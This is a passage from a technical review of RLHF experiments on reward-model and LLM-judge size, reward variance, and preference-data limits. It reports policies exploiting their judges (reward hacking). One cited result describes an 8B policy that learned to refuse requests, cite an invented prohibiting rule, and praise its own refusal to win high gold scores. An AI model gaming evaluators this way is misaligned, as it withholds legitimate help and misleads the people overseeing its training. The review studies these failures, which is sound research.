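Gao and colleagues saw the opposite, with their larger policy having moved less after the same number of steps. But they used PPO, and online DPO may move policies at different relative speeds. The number of usable pairs per step can also vary, because the training program discards conflicting verdicts. The KL records from the 2026 runs can't settle the matter, because the researchers could not fully reconstruct how earlier software had processed them, and some values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL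 distance.

In a small experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found that whether the larger policy hacked its judge sooner did depend on the measure. Policies of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters solved grade-school mathematics problems, and the judges scored their solutions without seeing the correct answers. Wang tracked how far each policy had closed the gap between the judge's initial rate of accepting wrong solutions and 100%. Under a 7B judge, the larger policy closed half of the gap after about 90 steps and the smaller one after about 192. The two policies closed 30% of the gap at nearly the same time, after 45 and 49 steps, and their KL distances at that point were not clearly different. Under a 3B judge, the larger policy took longer than the smaller one to close 30% of the gap.

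The experiment also tests relative size more directly. One 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of its 0.5B policy, and one 7B judge was 4.9 times the size of its 1.5B policy. Despite the 3B judge's larger size advantage, its policy reached the 30% threshold after 17 steps, compared with 45 for the policy under the 7B judge. Late in training, the figures were 82% and 41%, respectively. The judge's ability to tell right from wrong solutions seems to have mattered more than its size relative to the policy.

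Wang cautions that twelve combinations of policy and judge are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as their policies, so the experiment provides little evidence about much smaller judges. It also focuses on how quickly and how deeply policies exploited the judges. None of the judges produced a clear improvement in accuracy on held-out problems, so the experiment could not test whether a larger judge makes quality gains last longer.

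### The fitted slopes

To summarize their sixteen runs, Raychev and colleagues fitted the ratings with a formula for policy size $P$ and judge size $J$:

$$\text{Elo} = b_0 + b_P \log_2 P + b_J \log_2 J$$

The logarithms are base 2, so each slope is the number of points associated with one doubling. The two kinds of judge have separate coefficients.

| Judge type | Each doubling of the policy | Each doubling of the judge |
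|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
| Thinking | 119 | 116 |

Judge size therefore mattered nearly as much as policy size in these experiments. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the ratings, but a close fit is easier to get with six coefficients and only sixteen runs. The researchers present the formula as a description of their data, not as a scaling law.

The slopes also average over a wide range of sizes. Going from a 4B to a 14B answer-only judge, about 1.8 doublings, added 163 points, or about 90 per doubling. This is below the fitted slope of 136, so returns may already have been diminishing once the judge was larger than the policy.

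The same formula can be written in terms of relative size:

$$\text{Elo} = b_0 + (b_P + b_J)\log_2 P + b_J \log_2\!\left(\frac{J}{P}\right)$$

In this formula, a higher ratio of judge size to policy size always helps, and the effect doesn't change at the point where the two are equal. But the formula assumes that doubling the judge's size helps every policy equally. If larger policies need larger judges, doubling should help an 8B policy more than a 0.6B one. Only the 4B policy was trained with more than one judge size, so the formula's good fit is not evidence for or against this difference. Testing for it would take at least one more judge-size sweep, for example with an 8B policy and judges of 4B, 8B and 14B.

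### Dividing 12B parameters

Two of the combinations have 12B parameters in total but divide them in opposite ways.

| Division | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B policy, 4B judge | 1645 | 1402 |
| 4B policy, 8B judge | 1513 | 1488 |

The larger policy was the better choice by 132 points with answer-only judges, but the larger judge was better by 86 points with thinking judges. This is plausibly because the 8B policy peaked early under the 4B thinking judge, as extra capacity helps little when a policy soon starts exploiting its judge.

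The fitted slopes predict a smaller effect, with the larger policy leading by 40 points under answer-only judges and by 3 under thinking judges. The actual results each differ from these predictions by about 90 points, in opposite directions. Since the formula's prediction for a single run is typically off by about 51 points, its prediction for the gap between two runs could easily be off by 70, so chance may account for much of the reversal.

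Setups with the same total number of parameters can also need different amounts of compute. A thinking judge writes out its reasoning twice for every pair of stories, which can take far more compute than giving two one-word verdicts. The developer needs the judge only during training, but keeps using the policy afterward.

### Accurate judges that trained worse policies

On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than answer-only judges of the same size. But training with answer-only judges produced higher-rated policies in seven of the eight size pairs, with an average advantage of 107 points across all eight. Those policies also lost less after their peak, dropping an average of 60 points by the end of the run, compared with 130 for policies trained with thinking judges.

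The same thing happened across versions of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B thinking judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy on 40,000 prompts.

| Judge's training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy (%) | 59.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The version of the judge with 79.2% test accuracy trained a better policy than the one with 82.3%, so a developer choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong judge. The difference may not hold up in repeated runs, but it fits theoretical arguments that accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't determine how well a policy learns.

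Raychev and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that GRPO may be part of the problem, because it rewards a correct verdict whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. A judge could learn reasoning that works on stories by Reddit users but fails on the increasingly unusual stories a policy writes during training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite ranking on general instructions. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. Their judges were Qwen3 models that scored each response from 0 to 9. Among judges that scored without reasoning, larger ones generally delayed overoptimization and raised the peak gold score, but even a 14B judge did not prevent overoptimization. With a 4B reasoning judge, the gold score of an 8B policy kept rising until the end of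 training.

Static accuracy was misleading here too. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed slightly more with the gold evaluator than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

The two studies may differ because their judges learned to reason in different ways. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, then used GRPO. When they skipped the imitation stage, the 4B judge's agreement fell by less than a point, to 85.1, but its policies overoptimized much like those trained with non-reasoning judges. The thinking judges in the creative-writing study were also trained with GRPO alone.

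However, training a judge to imitate another model's reasoning doesn't always make it more accurate. Fein and colleagues trained judges on reasoning written by GPT-4.1, and these judges were 72% accurate on Reddit stories, compared with 78% for judges trained without reasoning. In the 2026 creative-writing study, a 4B judge trained on reasoning from the original Qwen3-32B model was only 64.7% accurate.

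Another possible explanation is that judges did best when they worked the same way as the gold evaluator. The creative-writing study had an answer-only gold evaluator, and answer-only judges usually won. The other study had a reasoning gold evaluator, and the winning judges had copied its reasoning. A judge that works like the gold evaluator would probably also make some of the same mistakes, as the largest reward models in the OpenAI experiments may have done. Repeating the creative-writing comparison with a thinking gold evaluator would test this explanation.

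### How far to trust the ratings

Raychev and colleagues used a second evaluator, a 235B Qwen3 model, to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the stories from the answer-only runs in 42 of 80 comparisons, a result they call inconclusive. But the Elo gaps between the same snapshots imply that the gold evaluator would have chosen the answer-only stories in about 60 of 80, or 75%. That is outside the 95% interval for the second evaluator's result, 42% to 63%. If answer-only judges do lead to better stories, the advantage is probably much smaller than the Elo ratings suggest.

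Highly rated policies could still write repetitive stories. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated snapshot began with the same line. The gold evaluator compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalize repetition across prompts.

Liu and colleagues found a more extreme failure when they read the stories and answers with the highest gold scores. The 8B policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule that prohibited it, and praise its own refusal. The 120B gold evaluator gave these responses high marks, even after the researchers added warnings about such tricks to its instructions. A rising gold score therefore doesn't prove that quality is rising, even when the evaluator is much larger than the policy.

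The creative-writing study used Qwen3 models for every judge, every policy and the gold evaluator. The 14B answer-only judge is the closest to the gold evaluator in both size and format, so some of that judge's advantage could come from mistakes the two share. The published uncertainty intervals account for the choice of comparisons but not for variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run.

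The experiments used the second judge to compare answer-only judges with thinking judges, but not to compare judges of different sizes. A fairly cheap experiment would be to show human readers stories from the policies trained with the 4B and 14B answer-only judges, without telling them which is which. If readers agree with the gold ratings, they will prefer the stories from the 14B judge's policy about 72% of the time.

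## Why the same reward model can suit one policy and not another

In the creative-writing experiments, thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges but usually trained worse policies. Razin and colleagues at Princeton University have a theory of how such reversals can happen with reward models that give scores. How fast a policy improves depends partly on how widely the reward model spreads its scores over the answers that policy tends to give. Neither accuracy nor size determines this spread. The same reward model can give one policy's answers clearly different scores and another policy's answers nearly equal ones.

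### Accuracy and reward variance

Accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the gold reward. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

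Since the responses come from the policy, a reward model has a different reward variance for every policy.

Reward variance matters because of how policy-gradient methods such as PPO work. They move the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score for the prompt. Each response moves the parameters in proportion to the distance between its score and the average. If all the likely responses score about the same, the policy barely moves. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't quickly speed up either, because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small.

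Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Their main theorem gives a minimum for it:

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the average is over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The same minimum time applies to the proxy reward and the gold reward. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer, since 10 is the cube root of 1,000.

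Training can take much longer than this minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. The theorem covers any language model that writes one token at a time. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. The network could also become more sensitive to its parameters during training, which would lower $C$ and weaken the bound.

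### Four answers and two reward models

In an invented example, a policy gives each of four answers a quarter of the time. One reward model ranks the answers perfectly but with tiny gaps between their scores, and another ranks them roughly but with wide gaps.

| Answer | Gold reward | Accurate reward model | Rough reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
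| D | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.3 |

The rough model orders four of the six pairs correctly. Its gaps are 30 times as wide as the accurate model's, so its reward variance is 900 times as high (0.1125 against 0.000125). The theorem gives a minimum training time about 9.7 times as long with the accurate model.

The next table shows the policy's average gold reward during training with exact gradients and no KL penalty. The policy has one adjustable number per answer, and the time units are arbitrary.

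| Training time | Accurate reward model | Rough reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At first, the gold reward rises 23 times as fast with the rough model as with the accurate one. It then levels off at 0.80, because the rough model scores B above A. The accurate model catches up at around 300 and eventually leads the policy to A. A developer who stopped at 100 would therefore choose the rough model, unlike one who had the compute to reach 1,000.

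A KL penalty could prevent a policy trained with the accurate reward model from ever matching one trained with the rough model. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the best policy under the accurate model has an average gold reward of 0.59, compared with 0.80 under the rough one. The penalty outweighs the accurate model's small score differences unless the developer also reduces the penalty.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the gold reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise quickly. The proof assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt and so can't transfer what it learns between prompts. The theorem shows that such reward models exist, not that accurate ones tend to train policies slowly.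 At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may be one reason the 70B reward model in the Tülu experiments helped best-of-16 much more than PPO.

### Tests with a 2.8B policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. Five proxy reward models differed in what share of their training pairs came from the policy's own responses rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth was the gold model with its scores on half the prompts divided by 1,000, which left every ranking correct.

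The researchers first put all the scores on a common scale. They sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts, then subtracted the mean of all 5,000 scores and divided by their standard deviation. Reward variance is then roughly the share of a reward model's total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses.

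| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model, half its scores shrunk | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

This normalization would remove the difference in scale between the two reward models in the four-answer example. It can't fix the shrunken gold model, because it multiplies the scores on every prompt by the same number, so half the prompts still have almost no signal.

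After half a pass through about 8,300 prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. The shrunken gold model raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did, and early in training a proxy worked better than even the unmodified gold model. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

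These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them artificial. In three variations with a 1B policy, reward variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the increase in gold reward, compared with 0.66 to 0.94 for the increase in proxy reward. This is expected, because wide score gaps speed up training whether or not the scores are right.

### Whether GRPO's scaling removes the problem

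GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which can remove the slowdown. If the policy in the four-answer example sampled each answer once, both reward models would produce the same set of rescaled rewards: 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The policy would then learn just as fast from the accurate model as from the rough one, and would end up better.

However, GRPO's scaling enlarges errors in the scores along with the real differences. If each score in the example had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the accurate model would put neighbouring answers in the wrong order 36% of the time, while the rough model's ranking would almost never change. Under GRPO, low variance is therefore a problem mainly because it makes the ranking more sensitive to noise, not because it slows training.

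*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum for the error in GRPO's gradient estimates. For a given amount of noise, this minimum is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance, and sampling more responses per prompt reduces it. *MMR1* (2025) similarly concludes that GRPO's guaranteed improvement per update is larger for prompts with higher reward variance.

Experiments suggest that the scaling helps only in some settings. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the scaling improved the quality and diversity of responses when a Bradley-Terry-style reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, used rewards for correct mathematics answers and found that the scaling helped a 1.5B policy but made no clear difference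 at 7B. They argue that it adapts the step size to each prompt, which is useful when prompts differ in difficulty.

When Razin and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with GRPO, reward variance poorly predicted how much a reward model would improve the policy. Two reward models were each 70% accurate on responses from a 1B Pythia policy. The one with lower reward variance (0.41 against 0.53) raised the gold reward by 0.13, and the other raised it by 0.07.

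Another way to use the theory is to change the scores themselves. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts them to raise their variance under the starting policy before applying GRPO. The adjustment must change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, because GRPO would cancel the effect of scaling all the gaps equally.

### The best reward model differs between policies

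Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. For example, a prompt may have two excellent answers, and each of two reward models may give a high score to a different one of them and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often gives the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favours the first. Under the other reward model, nearly all its responses get the same score, so it learns very slowly. The second reward model works better for a policy that often gives the second answer but almost never the first. This happens even if the two policies start out equally good, with the same average gold reward. The proof again assumes tabular policies and exact gradients.

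The researchers tested this with four public reward models of 2B to 8B parameters and six policies of 1B to 3B. The table shows the increase in gold reward, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | GRM-Gemma, 2B | RM-Gemma, 2B | GRM-Llama, 3B | RM-Tulu, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, SFT | **0.176** | 0.108 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.140 | 0.094 | **0.167** | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.280 | 0.274 | 0.278 | **0.320** |
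| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.248 | 0.243 | **0.272** | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.101 | **0.124** | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.094 | **0.099** | 0.091 |

The 8B reward model was the most accurate of the four on UltraFeedback responses, but it was best for only one of the six policies and worst for both instruction-tuned ones. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs, and the reward models differ in family and training data as well as size. The results therefore don't show that a smaller reward model would be better, all else equal, but they do show that someone choosing among public reward models shouldn't simply take the largest.

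RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward the most, but little of that increase carried over to the gold reward because its accuracy was low.

The same experiments offer some support for the idea that larger policies gain less from a given reward model. When the smaller and larger policy in each of the three groups are compared under each of the four reward models, the larger policy gained less in eleven of twelve comparisons. Reward variance was also lower for the larger policy in eleven of the twelve, which would fit with a stronger policy's answers being more alike. However, the researchers scaled the gold reward separately for each starting policy, so the gains are only roughly comparable. The larger policies could also have gained less because they had less room to improve.

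In a follow-up from the same group, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examined why the damage done by a reward model's errors depends on the policy. They prove, for a simplified class of policies, that wrong scores on responses the policy almost never gives have a negligible effect on training. Some errors even help. Suppose the average score is 0.5, and the policy gives a mediocre answer scoring 0.6 with 60% probability and an excellent answer scoring 1.0 with 5% probability. In the simplest case, training promotes each answer in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. That product is 0.06 for the mediocre answer and 0.025 for the excellent one, so the policy initially moves more towards the mediocre answer. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score could speed up learning.

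Shang and colleagues used these results to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Reward models that start from a different model

A reward model's starting point can matter more than its benchmark score. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. All 17 had 8B parameters, so differences in size could not affect the results. The paper's benchmark measures how well reward models identify good responses, mostly by testing whether they can pick the one correct response out of four.

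| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, built on Tülu 3 8B | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones, built on Tülu 3 8B | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu 3 8B, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. (The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so their absolute scores aren't comparable.) PPO with each of the nine good Tülu-based reward models brought the policy to almost the same score, although the reward models' benchmark scores differed by nearly 19 points. The highest PPO score, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only about 55 on the benchmark. A reward model needs to be reasonably accurate, but beyond that, higher benchmark accuracy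 did not improve the trained policy.

This makes benchmark gains from a larger reward model hard to interpret. In the same study, moving from 8B to 70B raised the best RewardBench 2 score by 4.0 points for Tülu-based reward models and by 3.3 points for Llama-based ones. Among the good 8B models, far larger score differences had no visible effect on PPO. Malik and colleagues did not run PPO with the 70B models, so the larger models might still have helped in ways the benchmark doesn't measure.

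The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 responses but raised the policy's PPO score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The clearest comparison is between reward models trained for one pass on the same combined preference data at the same learning rate. The policy scored 60.4 with a reward model that started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, but only 54.5 and 55.8 with two that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These two starting models share a base model and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

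Unfamiliar prompts caused a smaller drop. The two reward models in the last row were trained only on Skywork, a different preference dataset, while PPO used Tülu prompts.

The reason for the drop with Llama-based reward models is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were trained from, or from its close relatives. Perhaps a Llama-based reward model leads a Tülu policy to imitate Llama's style without improving its answers. The drop could also come from low reward variance on Tülu responses, which would take little compute to measure.

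A reward model and a policy don't always need to share a starting point. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models built on Gemma and Llama improved Pythia policies, and the best one for the 1B Pythia policy was built on Gemma. But they measured success with a gold reward model, whereas Malik and colleagues used benchmarks, whose scores are less likely to agree with a reward model's.

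A comparison between reward models of different sizes can be misleading if the two also come from different families. Suppose a 70B reward model gains one point from its size but loses four because it doesn't match the policy. It would look three points worse than an 8B reward model from the policy's own family. If the smaller reward model were the mismatched one, the benefit of size would look like five points instead of one.

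The OpenAI, Tülu and creative-writing experiments largely avoid this problem because each size comparison stayed within one model family. However, a reward model of the policy's own size can start from the same SFT model as the policy, while a larger one has to start from a different model. If sharing a starting model helps, these comparisons may slightly underestimate the benefit of a larger reward model.

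### Policies too weak to learn from the reward

The starting policy can also limit the gains, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the policy already gives occasionally. In the tabular theorem on accuracy, the guaranteed learning time depends on how often the starting policy gives a good enough answer. It is roughly 100 times longer for a policy that gives one once in 1,000 attempts than for a policy that gives one once in ten.

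*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* found that the more fluent small policies gained more from PPO. The researchers trained each of five models separately on simple children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles. The 70M policy's reward fell slightly on all three. On the stories, a 410M policy, which started out far more fluent, produced a higher-scoring response than its SFT version about 60% of the time.

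Fluent policies did not always improve, though. Eight of the fifteen combinations of model and text started with a perplexity below 20, the level the researchers propose as a rule of thumb. Five of these improved, but the three trained on news articles did not. The researchers conclude that PPO needs both a fluent policy and a reward model that can tell the policy's responses apart.

These results can't show which of the two was missing in the weakest runs. Each reward model started from its own policy's SFT model, so a weak policy always had an equally small and probably weak reward model. Training the 70M policy with the 410M policy's reward model would help separate the two. The gains are also increases in proxy reward, which may not reflect better text. The preference pairs were artificial, since the researchers made the worse response in each pair by cutting off a text, shuffling its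 sentences or taking it from another example. A reward model trained on these obvious faults may do little to improve a policy that already writes complete and orderly news articles.

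## How preference data limits gains alongside reward model size

Enlarging a reward model doesn't give it more comparisons to learn from. In the 2022 experiments, reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derive a more general limit. In their model, whatever the reward model's size, the achievable gain grows no faster than the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This result assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about which answers are good, but a pretrained reward model also draws on what it learned in pretraining. Experiments that vary both size and data suggest that better data can make up for a large difference in size, and that larger reward models often learn more from the same data.

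### The two halves of the limit

The model starts with a large pool of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response in the pool suitable with probability $p$, and the policy has to choose a suitable one. The starting policy chooses without any information about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy can consult $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, but its KL distance from the starting policy can't exceed $K$ nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain $\Delta$, the increase in average gold reward, satisfies

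$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

There are really two limits here, one from the KL distance and one from the data, and the lower one applies.

The KL limit comes from a standard inequality. For any function $f$ of the chosen response, the average of $f$ under the trained policy is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the starting policy. Take $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward and $t$ is any positive number. The average under the trained policy is then $t\Delta$. Under the starting policy $R$ is normally distributed, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

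$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-N sampling shows why a square root appears. The best of $N$ normally distributed rewards lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean when $N$ is large, and choosing it gives $K \approx \log N$ nats.

Preference data limits gains because $M$ comparisons can include at most $2M$ different responses. The rewards are independent, so the labels give no information about any other response, and choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. To gain anything, the policy must choose a compared response that suits the prompt. On average there are at most $2pM$ of these, and the policy can at best choose the one with the highest reward. The expected maximum of $k$ normally distributed rewards is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log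 k}$ above the mean. Allowing for prompts that none of the compared responses suit changes this bound to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The counting argument holds however the policy uses the comparisons, and would hold even if the policy had access to the exact gold reward of every response in the dataset. In this theoretical model, a larger reward model can therefore bring the gain closer to the limit but never above it.

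The limit is also nearly achievable. With 300,000 comparisons, one could compare every pair among 774 responses to rank them completely, then choose the highest-ranked suitable one. For large $M$ and $K$, this strategy comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. Noisy labels don't change that in the long run, because the share of comparisons each response wins still gives almost the right ranking.

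### What 500 times more data adds

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a factor of only 1.4, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the data from there would add less than 3%.

The actual increase in gains can be larger because it also depends on $p$. If each prompt suits only 1% of the responses, $\sqrt{\log(1+2pM)}$ rises from 1.60 to 2.95, a factor of 1.8. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues fit $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where the intercept $a$ also affects the ratio. With invented values of $a = -1.5$ and $b = 1$, the gain would double. The law therefore predicts the shape of the curve better than it predicts the benefit of a particular increase in data.

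Aouad and colleagues also suggest setting the KL budget at about $\log(pM)$, which is at most 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons. In the OpenAI experiments, PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-N for the same improvement, so this budget isn't a stopping rule for PPO.

### Knowledge from outside the comparisons

The rewards of real answers aren't independent. Two solutions with the same algebra mistake are both wrong, and a reward model that learned the algebra in pretraining can give both a low reward even if no comparison contained that mistake. A larger pretrained model usually has more such knowledge, so it can exceed the data limit, probably by more than a small model can. The KL limit still applies, even to a perfect reward model, because it requires only that the starting policy's responses have normally distributed rewards.

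Aouad and colleagues tested their reward models on new prompts with newly sampled responses. Taken literally, the theory implies no gain on responses that appear in no comparison, yet the gains were large enough to trace a clear curve. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. On that reading, a larger reward model might act like a higher $p$. Reward model size would then matter most when comparisons are scarce, since raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lifts the data limit by 37% at 600 comparisons but by only 12% at 300,000.

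The theory also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers breaks this assumption, because earlier labels have already steered the policy towards better answers. Using earlier results to choose each new pair can be far more efficient. If all the responses suit the prompt and the labels are noise-free, a knockout tournament with 300,000 comparisons finds the best of 300,001 responses, whereas comparing every pair with the same number of comparisons covers only 774 responses. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work.

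### A test with a 70B gold model

In the experiment, the gold model, a 70B reward model from NVIDIA, labelled pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two (600 comparisons) to all 1,000, so the results reflect greater variety as well as more comparisons. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters.

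The test used 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached at any tested N up to 8,192. They also reweighted the responses in favour of those with high proxy scores, which approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

Across proxy sizes, both selection methods, and labels with and without noise, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. It fit well even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. It fit clearly better than formulas in which the gain grows with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but the evidence favouring it over a plain $\log M$ is weaker. For the 0.6B proxies, $\log M$ fit about equally well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to distinguish because, over this range, a straight line in $\log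 M$ never differs from $\sqrt{\log M}$ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies.

The rewards were not normally distributed either. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the distributions had longer tails of bad answers than of good ones. The formula still seems to work, which suggests that the shape of the curve doesn't depend closely on the theory's assumptions.

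Proxy size could still have mattered even though the fit was good at every size, because the curve for the 4B proxy could have the same shape as the one for the 0.6B proxy but lie well above it. Aouad and colleagues show the peak gains for each size only in charts and don't report the fitted coefficients, so the paper gives no figure for how much the larger proxies added at equal data. They also didn't train a policy, and all the responses came from one 4B model. The experiment therefore supports the idea that data limits gains, but it doesn't test whether larger policies need larger reward models.

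### When more data helps only larger reward models

Studies that vary reward model size and preference data together mostly measure static accuracy. An early one is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which fits accuracy on helpfulness comparisons with

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^4}$$

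where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. According to this formula, doubling the data improves accuracy as much as making the reward model about 4.4 times larger.

The formula did not hold for a dataset of summaries, where behaviour changed rather abruptly between 200M and 13B parameters. The paper suggests that this may be because a 6B model wrote the summaries. If so, a reward model's size relative to the model it judges may matter, but the paper does not test this idea.

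The formula also treats the effects of size and data as separate, so extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. *WorldPM* gives reason to doubt this. As Wang and colleagues trained on more of their 15 million forum pairs, reward models of every size improved at detecting answers with deliberate flaws. On six tests of recognizing correct answers, however, the value of extra data depended on size:

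- The 1.5B model did not learn to generalize to any of the six.
- The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including graduate-level science.
- The 72B model improved on all six.

On tests of subjective preference, extra data didn't help at any size.

Wang and colleagues also trained 7B and 72B reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, without the forum pairs. The table shows their average scores across five tests of recognizing correct answers, corrected for length and formatting.

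| Preference data | 7B | 72B | Advantage of 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.4 | 65.5 | 1.1 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 64.2 | 68.0 | 3.8 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.3 | 73.5 | 5.2 |

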